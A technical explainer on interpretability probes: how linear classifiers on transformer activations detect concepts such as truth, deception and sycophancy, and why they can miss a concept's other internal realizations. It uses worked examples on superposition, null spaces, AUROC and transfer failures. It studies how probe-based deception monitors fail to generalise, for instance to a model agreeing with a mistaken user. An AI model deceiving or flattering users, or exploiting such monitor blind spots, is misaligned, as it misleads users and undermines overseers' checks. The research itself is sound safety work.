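# Whether interpretability probes detect a concept in every form it takes inside a neural network

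## Concepts, probes and internal realizations

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activity to predict whether a concept is present in the text the network is processing. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes that separated true from false factual statements almost perfectly inside Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight language model from Meta. But such probes did little better than guessing when the model changed its answer to agree with a user.

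A concept here is a property that people can name and label in examples, such as falsehood, refusal or the colour red. The network itself contains only numbers, but some quantity computed from them may rise and fall with the concept. Such a quantity is a feature. Many papers use "feature" for both the concept and the quantity, which makes it hard even to ask whether a network has one feature for a concept or several.

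### What a probe takes as input

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to the vector at each token position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the update in two steps, which together amount to

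new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output.

The attention part consists of several "heads" that copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get a vector it can add back to the original. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the neurons.

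An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer and one token position. The residual stream is the running sum to which all the layers add. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and lets later layers read what earlier ones wrote. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. One attention head works with far fewer, often 64 or 128, so two heads can write to parts of the space that do not overlap. What a layer writes stays there until another layer removes it, and the same paper reports hints that some neurons and heads do this by reading a component and writing its negative.

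Researchers can fit a probe at many places in a transformer. A model with 80 layers that processes 100 tokens produces 8,000 residual stream vectors. A concept may be easy to read at layer 20 and gone by layer 60, or present only at the last token of a sentence. Most probes use a single layer. Ying and colleagues chose layer 33 for Llama-3.3-70B and averaged the activations over the tokens of the text they were scoring.

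The usual probe is linear. It projects an activation onto a direction, which is a unit vector in activation space, by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. The sum is the score, and a high score counts as "concept present".

### Local codes, distributed codes and polysemantic neurons

A network can represent a concept with a single neuron or with a pattern across several. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares different codes using an example from a 1989 paper by Thorpe, in which neurons that are either on or off represent coloured shapes. In a local code, each combination has its own neuron, such as one for red circles and another for red squares. In a compositional code, one neuron fires for red and another for circles, so a red circle activates both. A dense code assigns each combination an arbitrary pattern across four neurons, which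 is enough for 16 combinations. Both the compositional and the dense code are called "distributed", but Olah argues that they have little in common. A linear probe can easily detect red in the compositional code but cannot detect most colours in the dense one.

A linear probe also detects red in the local code, by summing the activations of the neurons for red objects, though Olah doubts that such a network has a "red" feature. A probe like this can miss part of its concept. Suppose the training set contains red circles and red squares but no red triangles. The neuron for red triangles is then off in every training example. If training starts with all weights at zero, that neuron's weight stays at zero, and the finished probe gives a red triangle the same score as a blank input, an error that the training data would not reveal.

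Neurons in trained networks seldom have one clean meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a clean neuron for "blue" as one that has a large value wherever the word "blue" appears, stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when an experimenter changes its value. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give two examples of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One, in the image classifier Inception v1, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The other, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 paper by Geva and colleagues, in which the neurons of one small language model fired on an average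 of 3.6 identifiable patterns each. Attention heads are polysemantic too, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and neuroscientists have recorded the same kind of mixed response in animals.

Training can favour such mixtures even when a network has enough capacity to represent features separately. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive situations, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires in two situations, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

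### Three features in two dimensions

The better-known cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in very small networks trained on artificial data. Each network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them, and the experimenters varied how often each feature was zero. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

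Triangles also appeared in these experiments, and they are simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, with a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The activation is the sum of the active features' directions, and projecting it onto each direction gives three scores.

| Active features | Activation | Score on a₁ | Score on a₂ | Score on a₃ |
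|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The −0.5 in the top row is interference, because feature 1 changes the scores for features 2 and 3 although neither is present. A network can remove some of this interference with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The network then recovers a single active feature exactly and two at half strength, but three cancel out and leave the same activation as no features. So the arrangement works only if the features rarely occur together, which is why it appears in the experiments when the data are sparse. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap by +0.31, which a ReLU doesn't remove, so the network has to subtract a constant first. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) measures the crowding around a feature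 by summing its squared overlaps with all the others. The sum is 0.5 for the triangle and 1.5 for a regular pentagon. When it is 1 or more, some group of other features can activate the feature's direction as strongly as the feature itself.

A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane does. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard bound for randomly chosen directions. For the 8,192 dimensions of Llama-3.3-70B's residual stream, the bound allows more than 70 million directions with a 99 per cent probability that no two overlap by more than 0.1. The small overlaps still add up, and with k features active at once, the interference on any one score can reach k times the largest overlap. Garg and colleagues prove that if the network, or a probe, has to recover every feature by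 a linear projection, the number of dimensions must grow roughly with the square of k. With nonlinear recovery, it need only grow in proportion to k. A network could therefore in principle hold a feature that no linear probe reads well.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Most work with probes assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) states it as an equation, f(x) = A z(x), where f(x) is the activation for the input x, z(x) lists how strongly each feature is present (with at most K entries above zero), and each column of the matrix A is the direction of one feature. The triangle above is an example in which A has two rows and three columns.

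*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. Several language models place the days of the week on a circle, and no single direction can tell all seven apart. Tuesday and Sunday, for example, get the same score when projected onto Monday's direction. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because it allows for features that are not directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) raises another difficulty. Some directions seem to represent a value, such as a coordinate on a map, rather than the degree to which something is present, and these may break the rule that doubling a feature doubles its vector.

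Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general question with a specific, testable claim. For a given model, location inside it, feature and set of inputs, the claim is that some linear probe predicts the feature with an error below a stated tolerance. They separate this from the claim that the network uses the representation to produce its output, which takes an intervention to establish. They also point out that the mathematical arguments for linear structure apply to the last layer, while experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. Those arguments therefore do not justify a probe at layer 33.

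Even where the hypothesis holds, the direction along which a network stores a feature can differ from the direction that reads it best. Garg and colleagues call the first the representation vector and the second the probe vector. Suppose a network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). Projecting on (1, 0) to detect cats also gives 0.6 for every happy text. The vector (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so it detects cats better, even though it points about 37 degrees away from the direction that stores "cat". Two probes for the same concept can therefore differ because their training data contained different surrounding features, even if the network stores the concept along the same direction.

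### Four ways in which realizations differ

A realization is one way a network encodes a concept. Within a given network, three things specify it: a direction or subspace (such as a plane for the days of the week), the site where it occurs (a layer, token position or component), and the conditions under which the network uses it. The term recalls multiple realizability, the philosophical thesis that one kind of mental state can have many physical bases. Two realizations of one concept can differ in four respects.

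A concept's internal realizations can differ in direction at a single site. Ying and colleagues propose that this is normal for truth, with one direction at a layer separating true from false statements of almost every kind and others doing so only for particular kinds, such as statements about ethics or fiction. All of these directions are present in the same vector, and a probe trained on one kind of statement may learn a blend of them.

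A concept's internal realizations can differ in where they occur in the network. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a test of truth probes that its researchers trained on plain sentences and then applied to sentences inside a chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking in a conversation. At layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, the probes scored the true statement in a true-false pair higher 92 per cent of the time. At layers 24 to 30, they did so about half the time, as expected by chance. A researcher might therefore conclude that the chat format changes how the model represents truth or that it makes no difference, depending on whether they tested only the earlier layers or only layer 56.

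The way a network realizes a concept can depend on context even when direction and site stay fixed. Nanda and colleagues studied an example in 2023, a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. According to Lee and colleagues' account, linear probes trained to distinguish black discs from white ones reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, which seemed to be evidence against a linear encoding. Probes trained to distinguish "my" discs from "your" discs reached 99 per cent at the fourth layer. "My" discs are black when Black is to move and white when White is. The network therefore has two realizations of "black disc" along the same line with opposite signs, and whose turn it is determines which one applies. A probe trained only on positions with Black to move would score very well on those positions but misclassify nearly every disc on White's turn.

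Finally, realizations can differ between networks. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust every weight matrix to match, and get a network with identical outputs in which every direction has moved. A probe's direction therefore means nothing in a separately trained network unless someone works out how the two spaces correspond. Further training can also change how a single network represents a concept. Ying and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat models built from them. They trained new probes in each model on several kinds of factual truth, then tested them on pairs of honest and user-pleasing answers. The probes ranked 74 per cent of pairs correctly in the base versions of two Llama models, and 62 and 59 per cent in the chat versions.

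These four respects closely match what Lee and colleagues want every claim about linear representation to specify. Their model is the network, their location is the site and their set of inputs covers the context. A probe estimates the direction once a researcher has fixed the other three. The phrase "the truth direction of Llama" is therefore incomplete, because it names the network but not the site or the context.

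### Varied inputs and varied encodings

Very different inputs can activate the same direction inside a network, so a probe's success across languages or styles doesn't show that it detects a concept in every internal form. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to the bridge's name, to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions in several languages and to pictures. Another feature, for eyes, responds to the word, to the colon in a typed smiley and to lines of code that draw eyes on a screen. In each case, the different inputs activate a single direction at a single site. A probe that had found the bridge direction from English sentences might well pass a test in French, but this would tell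 us little about whether it would detect a second realization, if there is one.

A network can also encode truth differently in sentences with similar wording, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Germany", which are both true. *The Truth Was Never Gone (2026)* describes an earlier finding about probes that researchers train only on affirmative statements. Such a probe learns a blend of two directions, one that tracks truth in every sentence and one whose relation to truth depends on polarity (whether the sentence affirms or denies). For example, suppose the first coordinate represents the general direction and the second represents the polarity-sensitive one. The network encodes affirmative statements as (1, 1) when true and (−1, −1) when false, and negated statements as (1, −1) when true and (−1, 1) when false. The two coordinates are always equal in affirmative statements,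 so a probe trained only on those has no basis for separating them and weights them equally. With weights of 1, it scores true affirmative statements 2 and false ones −2, but it scores every negated statement 0. Adding negated statements to the training set fixes this, because only the first coordinate then matches truth in every example.

Surface similarity between inputs therefore doesn't reliably predict which cases a probe will handle. A test set in a dozen languages may exercise only one internal realization of a concept, while a set of short English sentences may exercise two.

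### Coverage and AUROC

Coverage is the share of a concept's realizations on which a detector's score still tracks the concept. Researchers usually evaluate a classifier by training it on a random portion of their labelled examples and reporting its accuracy on the rest, which does not measure coverage. Suppose a concept has four realizations, and 97 per cent of the collected examples use one of them while the other three account for 1 per cent each. A probe that reads the common one perfectly and guesses on the others gets 97 per cent right plus half of the remaining 3, or 98.5 per cent, although its coverage is only one in four. If half the cases it later meets use a realization it cannot read, its accuracy falls to 75 per cent. The original test did not reveal this weakness because a random split gives the test set the same mixture of realizations as the training set. More data from the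 same source would make the 98.5 per cent estimate more precise but would not expose the problem.

A transfer test gives evidence about coverage by fitting the detector on one kind of case and scoring it on another. Nobody has a list of all the ways a large model encodes falsehood, so a transfer test can expose a gap but cannot show that none remain. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data as diverse as possible but caution that "coverage is never guaranteed". There is also no agreed way to count realizations that overlap, as directions in superposition do. Experiments sample coverage at only a few points.

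Most of those experiments report the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Take four statements, two false and two true, and a detector of falsehood that scores the false ones 0.9 and 0.4 and the true ones 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a false statement with a true one:

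- 0.9 against 0.6: correct order
- 0.9 against 0.1: correct order
- 0.4 against 0.6: wrong order
- 0.4 against 0.1: correct order

Three of the four pairs are in order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a tie counts as half a pair.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector's ranking is reversed, not that its scores carry no information. Reversing the sign of every score in the example changes the AUROC to 0.25, but the detector still separates the cases as well as before. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on conversations in which the user had asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and it scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. *The Truth Was Never Gone* therefore warns that a result below chance does not by itself show that the network has stopped representing the truth.

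AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a shift in their overall level doesn't affect it. Adding 5 to each of the four scores leaves it at 0.75, but a monitor that raises an alarm above 0.5 would now raise one for every statement. In the role-playing experiments, moving from plain text to the chat template changed the general level of the scores at the layer where the ranking held. A detector can therefore keep a high AUROC on a new kind of case and still need a new threshold before anyone can use it.

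A low AUROC after transfer is also hard to interpret. For answers that please the user, it could mean that the chat model encodes this kind of falsehood in a direction of its own, but *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) disputes that reading. It reports that full probes for lying and for agreeing with a mistaken user point in nearly unrelated directions (the cosine between them is about 0.1), yet transfer in a Gemma model reached an AUROC of 0.83 when the probes were restricted to a smaller subspace that the two behaviours share. The paper's explanation is that the full probes had picked up details specific to each task. Ying and colleagues similarly found that one probe trained on all their kinds of truth and lying together did well on every one of them. The original probes did have a gap in coverage, but the activations contained a direction that would have closed it, which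 training on factual statements alone had not found.

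## How a linear probe picks its direction and what it misses

A linear probe consists of a weight vector and a threshold, and both depend on the examples a researcher collected. If those examples contain only one of a concept's forms, giving weight to the other forms does not improve the fit.

### Training a probe step by step

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, to detect deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and awareness that a situation is high-stakes. They started with pairs of examples that differ in the concept and little else. For deception, they placed each of 306 true statements once after a system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) describing the assistant as honest, and once after a prompt describing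 it as deceptive. They cut the last five words of each statement so that the model could still complete it truthfully or falsely. The remaining words are identical within a pair, so any difference in the model's activations on them must come from the prompt.

The next choice is which token positions to train the probe on. Bajwa and Poesio kept only the activations from the shortened statement, which made up 7 of the 56 tokens in one example. The system prompt contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", so a probe trained on the prompt's tokens could succeed by recognising a word. For sycophancy, they used the tokens of the model's reply. In 29 per cent of the non-sycophantic examples, the model agrees with a user who is right, so a probe that only detects agreement gets these wrong.

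A linear probe scores one vector at a time, so the researcher needs a pooling rule for a text with many tokens. The researcher can use the last token alone, average the scores of all tokens, or train extra weights that set how much each token counts. The best rule differed between behaviours. To choose the layer, Bajwa and Poesio compared AUROCs under cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the probe on part of the training data and scores it on the rest. This method finds the best layer only for the kind of example in the training set.

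Then comes the fit itself, for which they compared two common methods. The difference of means subtracts the average activation without the concept, μ₋, from the average activation with it, μ₊:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

The score of a new activation x is w · x. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b))),

and searches for the w and b that minimise

−Σ [y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))] + λ‖w‖².

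The sum runs over the training examples, and y is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The sum is large when the probe gives wrong answers high probability. The last term, called regularization, penalises long weight vectors, and a larger λ strengthens the penalty. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the difference of means uses only the centres of the two classes, whereas logistic regression uses every training activation and may separate the classes better.

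The two methods can give quite different directions for the same data. In the earlier example, a network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). If half of the cat texts and half of the other texts are happy, happiness cancels out of the difference of means, which is then (1, 0), the direction that stores "cat". Logistic regression with little regularization instead comes close to (1, −0.75), which reads "cat" without interference from "happy". If 80 per cent of the cat texts were happy and only 20 per cent of the others, the difference of means would be (1.36, 0.48), a blend of the two concepts. Researchers use matched pairs to try to prevent such blends.

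*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) brings the difference of means closer to logistic regression by multiplying it by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. This correction reduces the weight on directions along which examples of the same class vary widely. The paper applies it only when measuring accuracy. To trace how the model forms the concept, the paper keeps the plain difference, on the grounds that this direction has more influence on the output. Earlier studies, taken together, had suggested that logistic regression is best for detecting a concept and the difference of means is best for steering the model. Bajwa and Poesio found this pattern for deception and high-stakes awareness, but the reverse for sycophancy.

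The last step is to set a threshold, for example at the midpoint between the two classes' average scores. Bajwa and Poesio evaluated their probes by AUROC instead, because thresholds are not comparable between the two methods.

### The null space

A linear probe reduces thousands of numbers to one, so most changes to an activation cannot affect its score. If a change d is orthogonal to the weight vector, meaning that w · d = 0, then

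w · (x + d) = w · x + w · d = w · x.

For example, let w = (1, 2) and x = (3, 1), which gives a score of 5. Adding d = (2, −1) moves the activation to (5, 0), and the score is still 5. It would stay at 5 even if d were a thousand times longer. All the changes that leave the score the same make up the probe's null space. In the 8,192-dimensional residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B, the null space of a single probe has 8,191 dimensions. If a realization of the concept affects the activation only within the null space, the probe's AUROC on it is 0.5, however strongly the network encodes the concept there.

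The training data determine which directions end up in the null space. For logistic regression, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

w = (1/2λ) Σ (y − p(x)) x.

The weight vector is thus a weighted sum of the training activations in which badly predicted examples count most. Fitting b also makes the factors y − p(x) add up to zero. A coordinate with the same value in every training example therefore gets a weight of exactly zero, and it also cancels out of the difference of means. With enough examples and some regularization, a coordinate that varies only through noise usually gets a weight close to zero.

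### Two settings and a direction that works in both

A small example shows how a probe can fail completely in a new setting even though a better direction exists. Let u and v be orthogonal unit vectors, let y be +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction. The network encodes the concept differently in two settings:

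- Setting A: activation = y·u + noise
- Setting B: activation = y·v − 0.5·y·u + noise

When trained only on data from setting A, both methods give a probe along u (apart from sampling error), because v contains only noise there. In setting A, the probe's scores average +1 for positive cases and −1 for negative ones, a gap of 2. The difference between the scores of a random positive case and a random negative case has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(2 / 0.71) = Φ(2.83), or about 0.998, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In setting B, the same probe's scores depend only on the −0.5 component along u and not on the large component along v, so the gap is −1 and the AUROC is Φ(−1.41), or about 0.08.

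A probe along u + 1.5v gives positive cases an average score of 1 in setting A and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 in setting B. The vector has a length of about 1.80, so the noise in the score has a standard deviation of 0.90. The AUROC in both settings is Φ(2 / 1.27) = Φ(1.57), or about 0.94.

| Probe direction | How to obtain it | AUROC in A | AUROC in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | fit on A alone | 0.998 | 0.08 |
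| v − 0.5u | fit on B alone | 0.10 | 0.999 |
| u + 2v | difference of means on an equal mix | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| u + 1.5v | chosen to do equally well in both | 0.94 | 0.94 |

A common direction can therefore exist even when a probe fails to transfer. More data from setting A would not help to find it, because u is the best direction there, and a researcher who compared probes on held-out examples from A would reject u + 1.5v as the worse detector. Given a mixture of data from both settings, even the simplest method finds the common direction.

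The common direction also does not show that the network has a single realization of the concept. The network in this example has two by construction, and it stores nothing along u + 1.5v as such. With two settings, some direction ranks examples in both better than chance unless the two encodings point in exactly opposite directions, as they do for black discs in the Othello network when the turn changes. Such a direction also exists for any number of settings if their encoding directions are linearly independent, which is easy to satisfy in thousands of dimensions. Noise limits how well the direction works, so the important measure is the AUROC that a jointly trained probe reaches.

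Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a general formula for transfer between two settings. They consider a difference-of-means probe for shape that a researcher trains on red objects and tests on blue ones, after moving the threshold to the midpoint of the blue classes. If the scores are roughly normal,

error rate ≈ Φ(−α × g / 2σ),

where g is the distance between the two class means among blue objects, σ is the standard deviation of the scores within a class, and α is the cosine between the shape directions for red and for blue objects. A cosine of 1 gives the lowest error, 0 gives guessing, and a negative cosine gives an error rate above one half. In the example above, α is −0.45 for transfer from A to B, g is 2.24 and σ is 0.5, so the probe misclassifies about 84 per cent of cases.

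Training does not generally bring α to 1. Yang and colleagues measured α as a convolutional network learned from images of simple 3D shapes, and it levelled off well below 1. In a simplified, exactly solvable linear network, the two directions become parallel only if the inputs or the training targets contain no interaction between shape and colour. They also prove that two common nonlinear functions make directions less aligned. In Gemma 4, a language model from Google, and DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, removing such functions improved alignment and helped linear probes transfer.

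### A concept that no linear probe can rank

For some encodings, no better direction exists. Suppose a network stores two independent properties, a and b, along directions u and v, and each property is either +1 or −1. The concept is present when a and b are equal and absent when they differ, so its label is y = a × b. This is the exclusive-or function (XOR) with its labels swapped. Any linear probe has the form w = pu + qv, plus components along directions that carry no information about either property.

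| a | b | Concept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | present | p + q |
| −1 | −1 | present | −(p + q) |
| +1 | −1 | absent | p − q |
| −1 | +1 | absent | −(p − q) |

If all four cases are equally common, both classes have an average activation of zero, so the difference of means is the zero vector. No other choice of p and q does better, because the scores of each class are symmetric around zero. A positive case therefore outranks a negative one exactly half the time, and the AUROC is 0.5. Accuracy can be misleading here, because a probe with p = q = 1 and a threshold of 1 marks only the first case as positive, yet classifies three of the four cases correctly, or 75 per cent.

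The Othello network's encoding of black discs has this structure, because a disc is black when "this disc is mine" and "Black is to move" are both true or both false. A quadratic probe can detect such a concept directly because it can multiply coordinates. The network may compute the product and store it along a separate direction at a later layer, where a linear probe would find it. A linear probe's failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. Lee and colleagues separate three questions: whether the information is present, whether a linear probe can decode it, and how complex a decoder must be to extract it.

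### What a successful probe shows

Researchers often treat a successful linear probe as evidence for how a network organises its knowledge. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama model with 3 billion parameters sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes recovered the spatial relations almost perfectly, as well as nonlinear probes did, and the researchers concluded that the model encodes the relations linearly. They also tested whether the vector for "above and right" is the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right". The average cosine similarity between such sums and the actual vectors was 0.99 in a low-dimensional projection chosen to capture the relations, but 0.40 in the full activation space. The activations therefore contain the linear pattern, but much of what distinguishes them lies outside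 it.

A probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives the example of a probe for the height of whatever object the robot has been told to pick up. If that object is a red mug in every training example, the probe may learn the height of the red mug. It will then pass a test on new examples of the same kind but fail when the instruction names a bowl. Passing the first test establishes what the paper calls "weak decodability".

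A different worry is that the probe may do the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this, using ELMo, a language model that predates today's transformers. The real task was to label each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. Nothing in the language determines these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as

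selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on a control task with random labels. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored about the same on parts of speech (97.3 per cent) but reached 92.8 per cent on the control task, so its selectivity was 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely changed accuracy on parts of speech and raised selectivity to 16.6. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2 per cent) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have seemed better only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

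*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agreed that probes need controlled baselines but objected to this design. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which is not true of any natural language task. Researchers still use adapted control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when transplanted. Success depends partly on where in the reasoning a state comes from, so one of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than this control's by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another.

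Control tasks do not test whether the network makes any use of the direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number by least-squares regression. They describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance. Along each component, the fitted weight is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

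where n is the number of examples. Suppose that the target has a variance of 1, that one component has a variance of 4 and a covariance with the target of 1, and that another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without regularization, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the component that hardly varies. Yet that component's correlation with the target is only 0.1, which is about what chance alone produces with 100 examples. With λ/n set to 0.1, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01.

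Emneby and colleagues first tested this on a small transformer for which they could calculate the correct output exactly. Their unregularized probe had an error about 40 times lower than that of a regularized one, but moving activations along its directions had almost no effect on the network's output. The regularized probe changed the output mostly as predicted. They found the same pattern for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. Replacing one person's activation with another's along the unregularized direction brought the predicted decade no closer to the target, while doing so along the regularized direction roughly halved the error. The unregularized Llama probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on held-out examples. In the small transformer, however, the unregularized probe also did better on held-out examples, so ordinary validation would have led researchers to choose the direction that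 the network does not use. Emneby and colleagues note that their theory covers predictions of continuous quantities, whereas most probes classify, and that they tested only one language model.

### Linear readout from random features

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can succeed simply because the network computes a large number of varied features. For example, several hundred cosine waves with random frequencies and phases can be computed from an object's position in a picture without any learning. A weighted sum of enough such waves can approximate any sufficiently smooth function of the position, including each of its coordinates. A linear probe is a weighted sum, so with enough waves it can approximately recover the position.

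In the proof, the target is an average over all possible random features, each multiplied by a suitable weight. A network with d random features samples d terms of that average, so the expected squared error of the best probe falls at least as fast as 1/d. With enough features, a linear probe can recover the position from an untrained network.

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast this case with what they call a linear world model, in which a chosen set of factors, such as the positions of objects, accounts linearly for most of the variation in the activations. They propose three tests to tell the two apart, all based on R², the share of a quantity's variance that a prediction accounts for. An ordinary probe's forward R² measures how well it predicts the factors from the activations.

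Reverse predictivity measures how well a linear function of the factors predicts the activations. Suppose an activation has 100 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, of which two hold the factors and 98 hold something else. The forward R², for predicting the factors from the activation, is 1 because a probe can read the two coordinates exactly, but the reverse R² is only 0.02. The reverse R² usually can't reach 1, since two factors can linearly account for at most two dimensions of variation. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also compare it with a ceiling, the share of variance in the k largest principal components, where k is the number of factors.

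Spectral concentration measures the extent to which those largest components are linear functions of the factors. The remaining test, out-of-distribution transfer, checks whether the probe works on inputs unlike its training data. A linear world model should score high on all three tests, while a rich set of random features can score low on all three even if its forward R² is near 1.

They checked this in a simulation by converting two known factors into 256 random cosine waves and passing these through a small neural network. The untrained network reached a forward R² of about 1 once it had roughly 100 units per layer, while its reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. They then trained networks with 1,024 units per layer to output the two factors. The forward R² was 1.000 both with and without weight decay, a form of regularization that keeps a network's weights small, but the reverse R² was 0.99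 with weight decay and 0.78 without it. They explain this difference with the arithmetic from the regression example above. Reading a factor from a low-variance direction requires a large weight, so a penalty on large weights pushes the network to encode its factors along high-variance directions. Transfer was less informative in this simulation because very wide untrained networks came close to the trained ones.

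### Results from vision models and the limits of the tests

To test pretrained models, Kutluozen and colleagues built 20,000 artificial pictures, each with four people and two animals. Half show an underwater world and half a Wild West scene, with the same underlying layouts. The factors were the 12 coordinates giving the positions of the people and animals. The table compares a mid-sized version of DINOv3 with an untrained network of the same design.

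| Measure | Pretrained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with true positions after transfer to the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The untrained network had a forward R² of 0.66, so much of a probe's success can come without the network learning anything. Pretraining adds structure on every measure, but the model is still far from a linear world model. All six vision transformers tested had a higher reverse R² than their untrained counterparts. Within the DINOv3 family, the largest model had a higher forward R² than the smallest (0.91 against 0.86) but a lower reverse R² (0.17 against 0.26), so better decoding went with a smaller share of the variance explained. On celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, such as facial features,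 pretrained models reached 28 to 36 per cent of the ceiling and untrained ones 7 to 11 per cent.

Simpler pictures gave less consistent results. On dSprites, a standard set of plain shapes on an empty background, pretrained DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.09 and its untrained counterpart 0.61, although the factors were decoded more accurately from the pretrained model. The position and size of the shape determine most of the pixels in such pictures, so a network that does little more than copy its input scores high. Some comparisons on such benchmarks also changed sign when the researchers encoded the same factors differently, for instance an angle as a single value instead of a sine and a cosine. A high reverse R² therefore does not prove that a network has learned a concept.

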